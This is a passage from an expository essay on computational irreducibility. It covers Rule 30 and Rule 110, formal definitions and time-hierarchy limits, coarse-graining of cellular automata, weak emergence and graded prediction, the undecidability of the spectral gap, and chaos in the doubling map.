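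On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if a fair coin flip sets the colour of each cell in the starting row, every later cell is black with probability exactly 1/2. The result is correct, but the published proof relies on the false lemma that the exclusive-or of a fair random bit and any other bit is fair, even if the two are dependent. (If the two bits are always equal, their exclusive-or is always 0.) The result holds because flipping the starting cell n places to the left of a given cell in row n always flips that cell, so half of all possible starts make it black. This average over all starts does not determine what happens from a single black cell.

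There is hardly any theory on the third question. Wolfram notes that mathematicians can rarely prove that an explicit computation must be slow, and that most known lower bounds are little more than the time needed to read the digits of n. He thinks a method needing fewer than $n^2$ updates probably exists. One that took $n^{1.5}$ steps would be substantially faster, but the answer to his question would still be yes.

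Parts of the Rule 30 pattern do have shortcuts. Nersissian studies the diagonals parallel to the right edge, each of which repeats. The eighth repeats every 32 rows, and three binary-digit tests give the colour of any cell on it. But the period of the mth diagonal is more than m/2, so the periods grow without limit. The centre column meets a new diagonal in every row, so each of its cells would need a new set of tests, and constructing those tests also takes work.

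Wolfram also tried, without success, to find a shortcut for the centre column using neural networks. In another experiment, he trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution. It usually predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly. Because the network was small and the search informal, these results are weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

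### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 110

Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. From many starts, the automaton settles into a repeating background, and small structures that keep their shape move across it and collide. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed how to lay out a starting row so that these collisions carry out any computation, which makes Rule 110 universal. His layout needs a program in the middle and repeating patterns that continue forever on both sides, so the proof doesn't cover a start with a single black cell. The proof does imply that no algorithm can decide, for every starting row of this type, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

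In Cook's construction, imitating a Turing machine could take exponentially longer than running the machine itself. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the time to a polynomial, meaning a fixed power of the original running time. They concluded that predicting Rule 110, which means finding the colour of a given cell after t steps from a given starting row, is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a P-complete problem is one of the hardest in it, because every other problem in P translates into it. If a large number of processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 in a time that grew only like a power of log t, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

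We can infer little from P-completeness about how fast a single processor could predict Rule 110. P-completeness is also a property of the prediction problem across all starting rows. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, object that standard complexity theory measures how the resources a computation needs grow with the length of the input, so it can't classify a run from one fixed start. One way to avoid this problem is to keep the start fixed and treat the row number as the input, as in Wolfram's third question.

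### A formal definition of irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye take this approach in their definition. They consider programs that print row n for every input n. They want to capture the intuition that no such program can reach row n without going through the earlier rows.

Taken literally, this is too strict. A program could write B for black and W for white in all its working, and translate only the last row into 1s and 0s. It would never write any earlier row in its proper form, but nobody would call it a shortcut. The definition therefore has to allow programs that stay close to the automaton's path. It also ignores constant factors, because any Turing machine can be rebuilt to run, say, a thousand times faster by packing many squares of its tape into one symbol. The definition has three parts:

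1. Among the programs that write out rows 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, take the fastest, and call its running time T(n). For Rule 30, T(n) grows like $n^2$.
2. A program is an approximation of such a run if, before it prints row n, it writes intermediate results $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on in order, and a single converter can turn each $r_i$ into row i. Each conversion must take a negligible time compared with T(n)/n, the average cost of a row.
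3. The automaton is irreducible if every program that prints row n for every n is an approximation of this kind.

Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that for an irreducible automaton, no program is faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that prints row n for every n writes usable intermediate results along the way. Running the converter on each of these results gives a combined program that writes out every row, so it must take about T(n) steps or more. The conversions take a negligible part of that time, so the original program must take nearly all of it.

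The theorem holds in only one direction, because a computation can be slow without following the path. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method for computing the nth binary digit of π without computing the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. The method still takes more than n steps. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, therefore separates the two conditions and requires both.

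The limit on conversion time causes a problem when the output is a whole row. Row i has up to 2i + 1 cells, and the average time T(n)/n is proportional to n, so the converter can correct only a few cells in a row. The program that works in Bs and Ws then doesn't count as an approximation, because translating a row takes at least one step per cell. On a literal reading of the definition, this trivial program means that Rule 30 is not irreducible. The objection doesn't apply if the output is a single cell, such as the centre cell of row n, because translating one symbol takes one step. Zwirn and Delahaye extend their definition to any function that assigns a whole number to each n, which includes this case.

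Nobody has proved that Rule 30, Rule 110 or any process in nature is irreducible in this sense. Zwirn and Delahaye leave this as an open problem and list some candidates, including the two automata, $2^n$ written in decimal, the factorial n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) and the nth prime. Several of these look doubtful. Repeated squaring reaches a high power of 2 while skipping most of the powers in between. Zwirn makes the same point about powers of 3, and notes that the factors of n! can be multiplied in any order. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Meissel found a way to count the primes below a given number without finding each one. Shortcuts are easy to overlook even in familiar sequences, so the failure to find one for Rule 30 is weak grounds for being certain that none exists.

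### Problems that are provably slow

Computer scientists can prove that some problems require a lot of time, but they usually have to construct the problems for the purpose. The basic result, the time hierarchy theorem, implies that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Its proof resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, with a time limit added.

1. Take any program whose text is n symbols long, and ask whether it prints "yes" within $2^n$ steps when its input is its own text. You can always find out by running it for $2^n$ steps.
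2. Suppose that some method, M, always gives the right answer much faster than that.
3. Build a program, D, that applies M to the text it receives and then does the opposite. If M's answer is yes, D prints "no". If M's answer is no, D prints "yes".
4. Run D on its own text, after adding enough unused code to make sure that D finishes within its limit. Whatever M answers about D, D does the opposite in time, so M is wrong.

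Finer versions of the theorem separate time limits that are much closer together. For example, some problems can be solved in about $n^2(\log n)^2$ steps but not in about $n^2$.

Zwirn and Delahaye use the hierarchy theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by much. A well-designed universal machine runs other machines' programs with only a logarithmic slowdown. A method that sped it up by much more than this would make every program run faster, including the best programs for problems that the theorem shows have no faster solution. They put the greatest possible speed-up at a factor of about $(\log n)^2$, roughly 400 when n is a million. This is the closest that existing proofs come to Wolfram's general claim. The limit applies only to methods that work for every program a universal machine can run. Many individual programs still have shortcuts, such as the two-state machine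 that prints 010101.

The time hierarchy theorem also rules out a general shortcut for Rule 110 of the kind Rule 90 has. The time taken by Rule 90's digit test grows only with the number of digits in t. Suppose one test this fast worked for Rule 110 from every starting row that encodes a computation. Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown, so the test could give the result of any computation of $2^n$ steps in time polynomial in n, which contradicts the theorem. A smaller speedup, such as from $t^2$ steps to $t^{1.5}$, remains possible.

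### Is irreducibility a sharpening of Gödel's theorem?

Wolfram describes computational irreducibility as in effect "a sharpening of Gödel’s theorem". Gödel showed that no mechanical procedure can settle all of mathematics, and Wolfram thinks irreducibility means that no such procedure can settle all of science either.

Two modified universal machines show that irreducibility and undecidability can each occur without the other. Irreducibility is therefore not a stronger form of undecidability, since every irreducible system would then raise undecidable questions.

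The first machine has a delay. It makes the original machine's kth step at time $2^k$ and counts in between. To find its state at time n, you run the original machine for about $\log_2 n$ steps and work out the position of the counter. At time one million, the original machine has made only 19 steps. At time $10^{90}$ it has made 298, which an ordinary computer can reproduce at once. So the delayed machine has a good shortcut for every program and every n. But it halts exactly when the original machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever will. For any sound set of axioms, there are also programs on which it runs forever but this cannot be proved from the axioms.

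The second machine takes a program of n symbols and runs it on the program's own text, stopping after $2^n$ steps if the program hasn't finished. Every run ends, so whether the machine halts is decidable. Whether it prints "yes" is decidable too, and the record of the run proves the answer from very weak axioms. Yet by the hierarchy theorem, no method can give all these answers much faster than running the programs. The theorem doesn't establish Zwirn and Delahaye's further requirement that every method follow nearly the same path.

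Wolfram's comparison fits an ordinary universal machine, which has no delay and no alarm. No general method can predict its steps much faster than it makes them, and no algorithm can decide whether it will halt. The proofs of these two limits are closely related, but a system that has one limit does not necessarily have the other.

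## Coarse-grained cellular automata: what can still be predicted and explained

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, because pressure and temperature follow simple laws of their own. They call this coarse-graining, which means merging many detailed states into one. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether it also works for cellular automata, including those with no known shortcut for predicting their behavior. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They argued that Wolfram's pessimism about predicting complex systems assumes that the goal is to predict every detail.

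### A rule for blocks of cells

Their method has three steps:

1. Cut the row into blocks of N cells, and run the automaton N steps at a time. A cell can influence only its immediate neighbours in one step, so the contents of a block after N steps depend only on that block and the blocks on either side.
2. Choose a projection P, which assigns a single colour to each of the $2^N$ possible contents of a block.
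3. Check whether the projected colours follow a rule of their own. A block's next colour must depend only on the present colours of the three blocks, whatever their exact contents.

If f is the original rule and g the new one, the third step requires that

$$P\big(f^N(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big)=g\big(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\big)$$

for all possible contents $x_1,x_2,x_3$ of three neighbouring blocks. You can then project the starting row and run g for t steps, and you get exactly what you would have got by running f for Nt steps and projecting at the end. So the coarse description omits details but makes no mistakes about what it keeps.

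Rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking pattern. A cell turns black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. With N = 3, a block is coloured black if it contains 111 and white otherwise. The rule for blocks depends on how three adjacent black cells can arise. Their colours are determined by five cells in the row above, which contain three overlapping triples, and each triple must be 111, 100 or 001. No permitted triple starts with 01. The first triple therefore can't be 001, because the second would start with 01. It can't be 100 either, because the second would have to be 001 and the third would start with 01. So the first triple must be 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well, and all five cells must be black.

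By the same argument, five adjacent black cells require seven in the row above, and seven require nine. A block is therefore black after three steps if and only if it and both its neighbours were black at the start. This is Rule 128, under which black regions shrink from both ends until they vanish.

This gives a forecast about Rule 146. In a random row of a million cells, the longest run of black cells is usually about 20 cells, so after about ten steps there are almost certainly no three adjacent black cells left, and none will ever appear. But from then on the coarse picture is blank, while the original automaton keeps producing its random-looking pattern.

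Other coarse descriptions keep more of what people care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and used three colours, for no cars, one car and two cars. The resulting automaton shows empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, but not the positions of individual cars. Rule 90 coarse-grains to itself if you colour a pair black when exactly one of its cells is black.

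### Which rules they could coarse-grain

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings, some needing more than two colours, for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. None of the transitions they found between elementary rules turned a simple rule into a complicated one. The other 16 rules were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They didn't know whether these 16 rules can be coarse-grained, but suspected that their search had been too small.

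The search gets large very quickly. There are 65,536 ways to project blocks of four cells onto two colours, and about $3.4\times10^{38}$ ways for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided most of this work by building up each projection one block pattern at a time and abandoning it at the first contradiction. On an ordinary laptop, they checked every pair of elementary rules for block sizes up to seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 remaining rules. Nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size. (In physics, the coarse-graining procedure can itself be uncomputable, as the problem of the spectral gap will show.)

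Rule 110 has several known coarse-grainings, but none is much use. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 possible contents always have the same long-term effects, so 63 colours are enough. With blocks of twelve cells, 1,131 of the 4,096 colours are unnecessary. These descriptions keep everything that matters in the long run, so the new automata are as complicated as Rule 110.

The other coarse-graining is to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. It works because Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can occur only in the starting row. If you colour a block of five cells black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white after the first coarse step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grant that this is trivial. Song and Grochow point out that every coarse-graining to Rule 0 works by marking only blocks that the automaton never produces. Many of their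 56 new results are of this type, so the count of 240 rules overstates how often coarse-graining gives a useful forecast.

Rule 30 doesn't have even a trivial coarse-graining to Rule 0, because it can produce every block of cells. Flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the cell's next colour, so you can construct a row that produces any given block by working from right to left and choosing each left neighbour to suit. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would succeed, partly because nearly all randomly chosen rules fail to produce some block once the blocks are big enough, but that reason doesn't apply to Rule 30. A further experiment excluded such cases and also supported their suspicion, but it too used randomly generated rules, and Rule 30 could be an exception.

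Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton with 14 colours is a better example than Rule 110. Their construction leaves some entries in the rule table open. If each open entry leaves the cell unchanged, the automaton has a four-colour coarse-graining in which nothing ever changes. The coarse picture shows where three types of lasting structure are and omits the more complicated activity. So a system can be universal, and have undecidable questions about it, while some of its visible features are easy to forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducible systems can be predictable. But they use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, and universality doesn't prove that a system has no shortcut.

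### Pockets of reducibility and a neural network

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems have predictable aspects, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility. He thinks that every such system has infinitely many, and that scientists mostly study systems where they can find some. But having infinitely many may not be very useful. At every block size that Israeli and Goldenfeld examined, Rule 110 had new impossible sequences that contained no shorter impossible ones. Each of these sequences is a pocket of reducibility, but very few people would be interested in any of them.

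Machine learning might find more useful pockets. Wolfram tested this in 2024 with the network mentioned earlier, which had 59 layers and 800,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The network had to continue the pattern of an automaton 64 cells wide without running the automaton's rule. In each example, it received the top half of the pattern and had to predict the bottom half as probabilities for the colours of the cells. It could not simply memorise the answers, because 64 cells have about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible starting rows.

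The network predicted well only where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere, once a prediction went slightly wrong, the errors grew. More training helped up to a point. Wolfram doubted that further training would help much, but he could not rule it out because the network's error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training.

### Weak emergence

A flock of birds or a traffic jam consists only of its parts and what they do, yet people who know the parts often can't predict features of the whole. Philosophers call these features emergent and disagree about why they are hard to predict. Some believe they are something over and above the parts, as the mind might be over and above the brain. Others, such as Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, thought that a feature seems emergent only until scientists find the theory that explains it.

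Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, took an intermediate position. He called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but only by simulation. A pendulum's position is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it directly. The position of a ball in a pinball machine seems to be, because the only known way to find it is to follow the ball from bumper to bumper. Somebody may yet discover a formula for pinball, but Bedau argued that none exists if the process is computationally irreducible. The ball's position would then be weakly emergent for any observer.

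This makes weak emergence hard to establish. Nobody has proved that a pinball machine or Rule 30 is irreducible, so nobody can be certain that their patterns are weakly emergent. The disappearance of long black runs in Rule 146 is not weakly emergent, because the argument about triples derives it without a simulation.

In *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008), Huneman objected to defining emergence by comparing wholes with their parts, because that makes many ordinary properties emergent. Like Bedau, he instead counted a phenomenon as emergent when there is no shorter way to predict it than simulation. He added that an interesting emergent phenomenon should show stable regularities at the larger scale. In his account, something like coarse-graining explains how such regularities can arise from unpredictable parts. Albert and Culik's automaton, which produces lasting structures, would be an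 example if it is irreducible.

### Does a complete run explain a pattern?

Suppose you have Rule 30, its starting row and a record of the first million rows. You can explain why any particular cell is black by pointing to the three cells above it, then to the five cells above those, and so on to the starting row. Each step is exact. If the pattern is weakly emergent, no derivation is much shorter than this one, and one could argue that these steps are all the explanation anyone can have.

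But the record on its own reproduces the pattern without explaining it. It provides the same kind of answer for every feature, important or accidental. It shows that about half the cells in the centre column are black so far, but not whether this depends on the starting row or why the proportion shouldn't drift later. The argument about Rule 146, by contrast, covers every later time and every starting row, including rows nobody has simulated. It also identifies the lengths of the runs of black cells as what matters.

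Comparing many runs gets closer to an explanation. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, discusses how complex-systems researchers repeat a simulation with different parameters and compare the results to make qualitative predictions. If the same pattern appears in a thousand runs from different initial states, its cause is probably in the rule and not in any one initial state, but the comparison doesn't show how the rule produces the pattern.

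Limits on explaining an automaton can therefore apply to one question about it and not to another. For example, nobody has a short account of which cells Rule 146 turns black, but a three-line argument explains why its large black regions disappear.

### Prediction comes in degrees

Bedau and Huneman both rely on irreducibility to guarantee that nobody can predict an emergent phenomenon without simulating it. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility guarantees much less. Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several possible meanings.

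The limit on prediction might just be a consequence of the halting problem. In that case, no single method predicts the outcome for every system and every starting state, but scientists rarely need one, and different methods may still work for large groups of cases.

Irreducibility might instead mean that no algorithm is faster as the number of steps grows, as in Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. This compares algorithms only in the long run, so it doesn't determine which one finishes first in the time that a forecaster cares about. For example, suppose a colony starts with one bacterium and doubles every generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes $2^n-1$ additions for n generations, while doubling the total takes n operations. A wasteful program that uses 100 operations for each doubling is still far faster than one-at-a-time addition in the long run, but it is slower up to the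 ninth generation (900 operations against 511). Even without a better algorithm, a fast computer can simulate a slow one and produce the same results sooner.

On another reading, irreducible problems are NP-hard, which roughly means that no known algorithm solves every case exactly in polynomial time. But people often find good approximate solutions to such problems quickly, such as wedding seating plans. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that coarse-graining can make an irreducible automaton predictable. His example, the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, is a poor one because it predicts only the absence of a sequence that never occurs.

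He concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the forecaster must cover all cases, unlimited time or perfect precision. No real forecast meets such standards. Instruments have limited accuracy, many laws give only probabilities, and small errors grow. Forecasters therefore grade predictions instead of sorting them into successes and failures. One common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950:

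$$B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(p_{ij}-E_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Here n is the number of forecasts and r the number of possible outcomes. The forecaster gave outcome j the probability $p_{ij}$ on occasion i, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. With two outcomes, the score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines four forecasters over ten days, on all of which it rains:

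| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 100% sure of rain every day | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% sure each day, right on six days | 0.48 |
| Bold | 90% sure each day, right on the same six days | 0.66 |
| Demon | 100% sure of sunshine every day | 2 |

Cautious's penalty is $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$ on a day when it is right and $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$ on a day when it is wrong, which gives an average of 0.48. Bold loses almost nothing on the six good days but 1.62 on each of the four bad ones. Saying 50% every day would score 0.5, so Cautious does slightly better than that and Bold does worse.

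This creates a dilemma for Bedau. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can predict a system perfectly and completely, everything in nature is unpredictable, so everything is emergent and the term doesn't distinguish anything. If an imperfect forecast counts as a prediction, irreducibility doesn't guarantee that prediction is impossible. Huneman's account has the same problem at the level of the parts. Bedau has also suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of computation needed to derive a phenomenon. But as Hovda acknowledged, that amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step, so it isn't a fact about the phenomenon alone.

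### Questions that depend on exact detail

The argument shows only that irreducibility doesn't rule out partial success, not that partial success is achievable. For a single cell far down Rule 30's centre column, a forecast of "50% black" gets an error score of 0.5, and running the automaton gets 0. Nobody knows a method that gets below 0.5 with much less computation than running the automaton. The proportion of black cells in the column's first billion is easier to forecast, and "between 49.9% and 50.1%" is correct and takes no computation.

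The best reply to Tabatabaei Ghomi is that some questions depend on exact detail. In Rule 146, changing a few cells of the starting row can leave the coarse picture unchanged while the differences between the two detailed patterns spread without limit. Someone who knows only the coarse picture can't tell which of the two patterns a given cell belongs to. The Goldbach program stops if a single even number fails its test, so being right about nearly all even numbers isn't enough to predict whether it stops.

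Such standards are unrealistic for weather or pinball, as Tabatabaei Ghomi could answer, but they are normal for computers, which routinely produce exact outputs. If an automaton is doing a calculation and the answer is in one cell, a forecast that gets 99% of the row right can still get the answer wrong. His objection therefore refutes the general claim that irreducible systems are unpredictable, but for any particular question, one still has to find out how much detail the answer depends on.

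## The spectral gap: an undecidable question about matter

Whether a material has a spectral gap is a standard question in physics, and it is undecidable for the same reason as the halting problem. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a quantum system's lowest state, or ground state, and the next state up. If a material has a gap, exciting it at very low temperature takes at least that much energy, and distant parts of it are almost uncorrelated. A gapless material responds to arbitrarily small amounts of energy, and its parts can be correlated over long distances. When a change in, say, a magnetic field closes the gap, the material goes through a phase transition.

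Proving that a particular model has a gap can be very hard. In 1983, Duncan Haldane conjectured that certain chains of magnetic atoms are gapped. Simulations strongly supported him, but the conjecture still lacked a proof when Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved, in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, that no single algorithm can answer such questions for every material.

### The question and the theorem

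Their materials are square grids of L by L particles. Each particle has d possible states, only neighbours interact, and the interactions are the same everywhere. Three finite matrices therefore describe the whole material: one for neighbours in a row, one for neighbours in a column and one for single particles. If $\lambda_0(L)$ and $\lambda_1(L)$ are the two lowest energies of the grid, its gap is

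$$\Delta(L)=\lambda_1(L)-\lambda_0(L).$$

A material is gapped if it has a single ground state and $\Delta(L)$ stays above some fixed positive number for all sufficiently large L. It is gapless if the energy levels just above the ground state get closer together as L grows and, in the limit, fill an interval. Some materials fit neither definition, but the problem is undecidable even when the material is guaranteed to fit one of them.

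Cubitt and colleagues constructed one material for each whole number n. If a fixed universal Turing machine halts on input n, the material has a gap of at least 1, in units where no interaction is stronger than 1. If the machine runs forever, the material is gapless. An algorithm that could tell gapped materials from gapless ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

The basic idea is older. In *Uncomputability and physical law*, Lloyd (2013) recalls his 1992 argument about a quantum computer designed by Richard Feynman. If a run halts, it passes through finitely many states, which gives separate energy levels, while an endless run gives a continuous range. But that device was designed to compute, and it's much less obvious that a uniform grid of particles could do the same.

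### How to build a computer into a ground state

A Turing machine runs step by step, whereas a ground state doesn't change. Feynman's solution was to put the whole run into one state, as a quantum superposition of all its steps:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}|t\rangle|\psi_t\rangle.$$

Here $|t\rangle$ is a clock's reading and $|\psi_t\rangle$ is the machine's configuration at that time. Daniel Gottesman and Sandy Irani later found interactions, identical for every pair of neighbouring particles in a chain, that raise the energy of any state in which one step doesn't follow from the previous one. The lowest-energy state is then a correct record of the run.

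The input n has to be encoded in matrices whose size stays fixed, however large n is. Cubitt and colleagues used the binary digits of n as the digits of an angle that appears in one of the matrices. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so for n = 13 the angle is binary 0.1101 of a full turn. The computation starts with phase estimation, a standard quantum procedure that reads these digits and writes them on the tape. The universal machine then runs on that input.

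One more interaction adds energy if the halting state appears in the record. But the added energy shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$ for a run of T steps, so a single copy of the machine makes no difference on a large grid. The grid needs many copies, and nobody can compute in advance how much tape each will need. Robinson tiles solve both problems. They are square tiles with marked edges that can cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and these patterns contain squares of every size that is a power of 4. Cubitt and colleagues made the particles act as tiles and placed a copy of the machine along one edge of every square.

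If the machine halts, every square above a certain size contains a complete run and adds a little energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total energy grows without limit. If the machine never halts, the total stays below zero. (Breaking the tile pattern could stop some copies from halting, but Cubitt and colleagues proved that this costs more energy than it saves.)

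To turn this into a question about the gap, they combined the computing material with a well-understood gapless one and gave every particle an extra state. When all the particles are in the extra state, the energy is 0. The other energies are either at least 1 or belong to a continuous band that starts at the energy of the computing part. If the machine halts, the band starts far above 0, which leaves a gap. If it doesn't halt, the band starts below 0 and the material is gapless.

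A material whose machine halts looks gapless until the grid is large enough to hold the complete run. No algorithm can compute an upper bound on this size for every n, for the same reason that none can compute an upper bound on the Busy Beaver numbers. A material built from the six-state machine that runs for more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$ steps before halting would be gapped, but it would look gapless at every size that fits in the observable universe.

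### Chains, and one material with an unprovable gap

Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* that the gap is undecidable even for chains of particles. Physicists had good reasons to expect chains to be easier than grids. Efficient algorithms can find the ground state of any gapped chain. Tiles in a single row also can't force a pattern that never repeats, because once a tile occurs a second time, the stretch between its two occurrences can repeat forever.

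Instead of tiles they used markers, a special particle state that cuts the chain into segments. Each segment has its own copy of the machine. Two effects compete:

- Every segment lowers the energy by a small bonus, which shrinks very quickly as the segment gets longer.
- If the machine runs out of tape before halting, the segment pays a penalty that is always larger than its bonus.

If the machine never halts, every segment adds energy and the total can't fall below zero. If it halts, the lowest energy comes from cutting the chain into segments just long enough for a complete run. Each segment contributes a tiny negative amount, and the number of segments grows with the chain, so the total eventually falls below any limit and a continuous band of energy levels falls with it. A chain is therefore gapless if its machine halts and gapped if it doesn't, the reverse of the result for grids. A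 simulation of a chain far too short for the gap to close would find a plain ground state with a constant gap above it. The efficient algorithms for gapped chains thus assume that a gap exists, which no algorithm can check in general.

For any suitable set of axioms, there are materials whose spectral gap can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Cubitt and colleagues knew this in 2015 but couldn't name such a material. *A Note on the Second Spectral Gap Incompleteness Theorem* (Cubitt, 2021) gives an example based on the Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. A chain built from this machine is gapped exactly if ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove. Cubitt used the machine with 7,910 states, but the theorem holds for any Turing machine, so the 215-state machine would also work.

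Cubitt states his result for every consistent system, which is slightly too strong. His argument works for sound systems, which prove only true statements, but it can fail for others. For example, Peano arithmetic stays consistent when we add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new system proves, falsely, that a search for its own contradictions will succeed, and hence that the corresponding chain is gapless.

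### What infinite size and special design leave open

For any particular L, the energies of the grid are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a computer can find its gap to any desired accuracy. Only the behaviour as L grows without limit is undecidable. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* describes the infinite lattice as essential to results of this kind. Even for finite grids, though, the matrices get large very quickly. The matrix for a 10 by 10 grid of two-state particles has $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$.

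Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, makes this point against the philosophical argument that the theorem is meaningless because finite systems are computable. The limit for a real crystal is intractability, since an algorithm exists but nobody could carry it out. In practice, the theorem matters for extrapolation. Physicists usually calculate the gap for a series of small systems and extend the trend, but Cubitt and colleagues have shown that no such method is reliable for every material.

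It may still be reliable for every material anyone cares about. Cubitt and colleagues call their own models "highly artificial". They didn't work out the number of states per particle, but expected it to be enormous. At the other extreme, Sergey Bravyi and David Gosset completely solved the problem for chains of two-state particles in which the ground state minimises every interaction separately. Nobody knows how many states per particle make the gap undecidable, and nobody has shown that Haldane's chains or any other natural material are among the hard cases.

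Tachikawa adds that such a result is less surprising for a broader class of systems, because a broader class offers more ways to build a computer. He constructed a quantum field theory that has a certain symmetry-breaking property if and only if ZFC is consistent, but played down its importance because such theories can contain almost any function one chooses. Grids with uniform interactions between neighbours are a much narrower class, which is why the 2015 theorem surprised people in the field.

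The result for chains also depends on the chains having ends. A chain of N particles has only N − 1 neighbouring pairs, and the construction uses this difference to set its energies. Bausch and colleagues have only a restricted version for closed rings.

### A small change that makes the gap decidable

Real materials never match a specification exactly, so it matters whether the undecidability survives small changes. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, July 2026) showed that small changes can remove it in chains. Lucia also helped prove the 2018 theorem.

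Their change affects only the markers. In the original chain each marker costs an energy of 1/2, which almost exactly cancels the energy of the segment beside it. What remains is the tiny bonus, and for a segment of w particles it is at most

$$2^{-2^w}.$$

Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a further energy penalty ε to every marker. However small ε is, segments longer than some critical length then add more energy than they remove, even if the machine halts on them. The chain can be gapless only if the machine halts on a shorter segment. A machine with a limited tape has finitely many configurations, so a finite calculation can settle the question.

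The critical length is short. If ε is $10^{-80}$, no segment of nine or more particles can lower the energy. Just to read the input, the machine needs five more particles than the input has binary digits, so only inputs of up to three digits can still give a gapless chain. For every fixed ε, all but finitely many of the chains are gapped.

The theorem covers only one change to one family of chains. It doesn't show that every small change makes the gap decidable, or that no sturdier construction exists. Bausch and colleagues had argued that small changes to the non-quantum part of the interactions would be harmless, because the energies there are of ordinary size. The new term is such a change, but it competes with the bonus, whose energy is not of ordinary size. It is not known whether a similar change would work for grids. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think that no comparably simple one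 would, since the grids rely on the rigid pattern of the Robinson tiles and not on a delicate cancellation. For the known chains, though, undecidability requires an accuracy that no physical material could have.

### Coarse-graining with an uncomputable result

Coarse-graining made some features of complicated automata easy to predict. Physicists use a version of it, renormalisation, to find out how a material behaves at large scales. They merge neighbouring particles into blocks, discard the states that don't matter at low energy, work out how the blocks interact, and then repeat this on the blocks. Many different materials end up with the same simple description, which explains why they behave alike.

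Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, constructed such a procedure for the undecidable grids. A computer can carry out each round efficiently, and no round changes whether the material is gapped. The descriptions always approach one of two end points, a gapped one that resembles a simple magnet in a magnetic field or a gapless one that resembles another standard model. But no algorithm can decide, for every n, which one they approach. The descriptions of two materials can also stay arbitrarily close for an uncomputably large number of rounds and then separate abruptly. So the final outcome of a coarse-graining can be unpredictable even when every step is exact and easy to compute.

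### Chaos and the doubling map

Watson and colleagues contrast this with chaos, where nearby starting points separate steadily from the beginning. The doubling map is about the simplest chaotic system. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part if there is one. After n steps, a start at $x_0$ has reached

$$x_n=2^n x_0 \bmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole part. Starting from 0.2, the map gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 again, so after a million steps it is back at 0.2. Since there is a formula for every future state, the map is not computationally irreducible.

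In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. If you measure the starting number to 20 binary digits, an accuracy of about one in a million, after 20 steps you have no information left about where the number is. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only ten steps to the forecast. Ordinary computer arithmetic has the same problem, since it stores 0.2 to 53 binary digits, and after 54 doublings the result is exactly 0.

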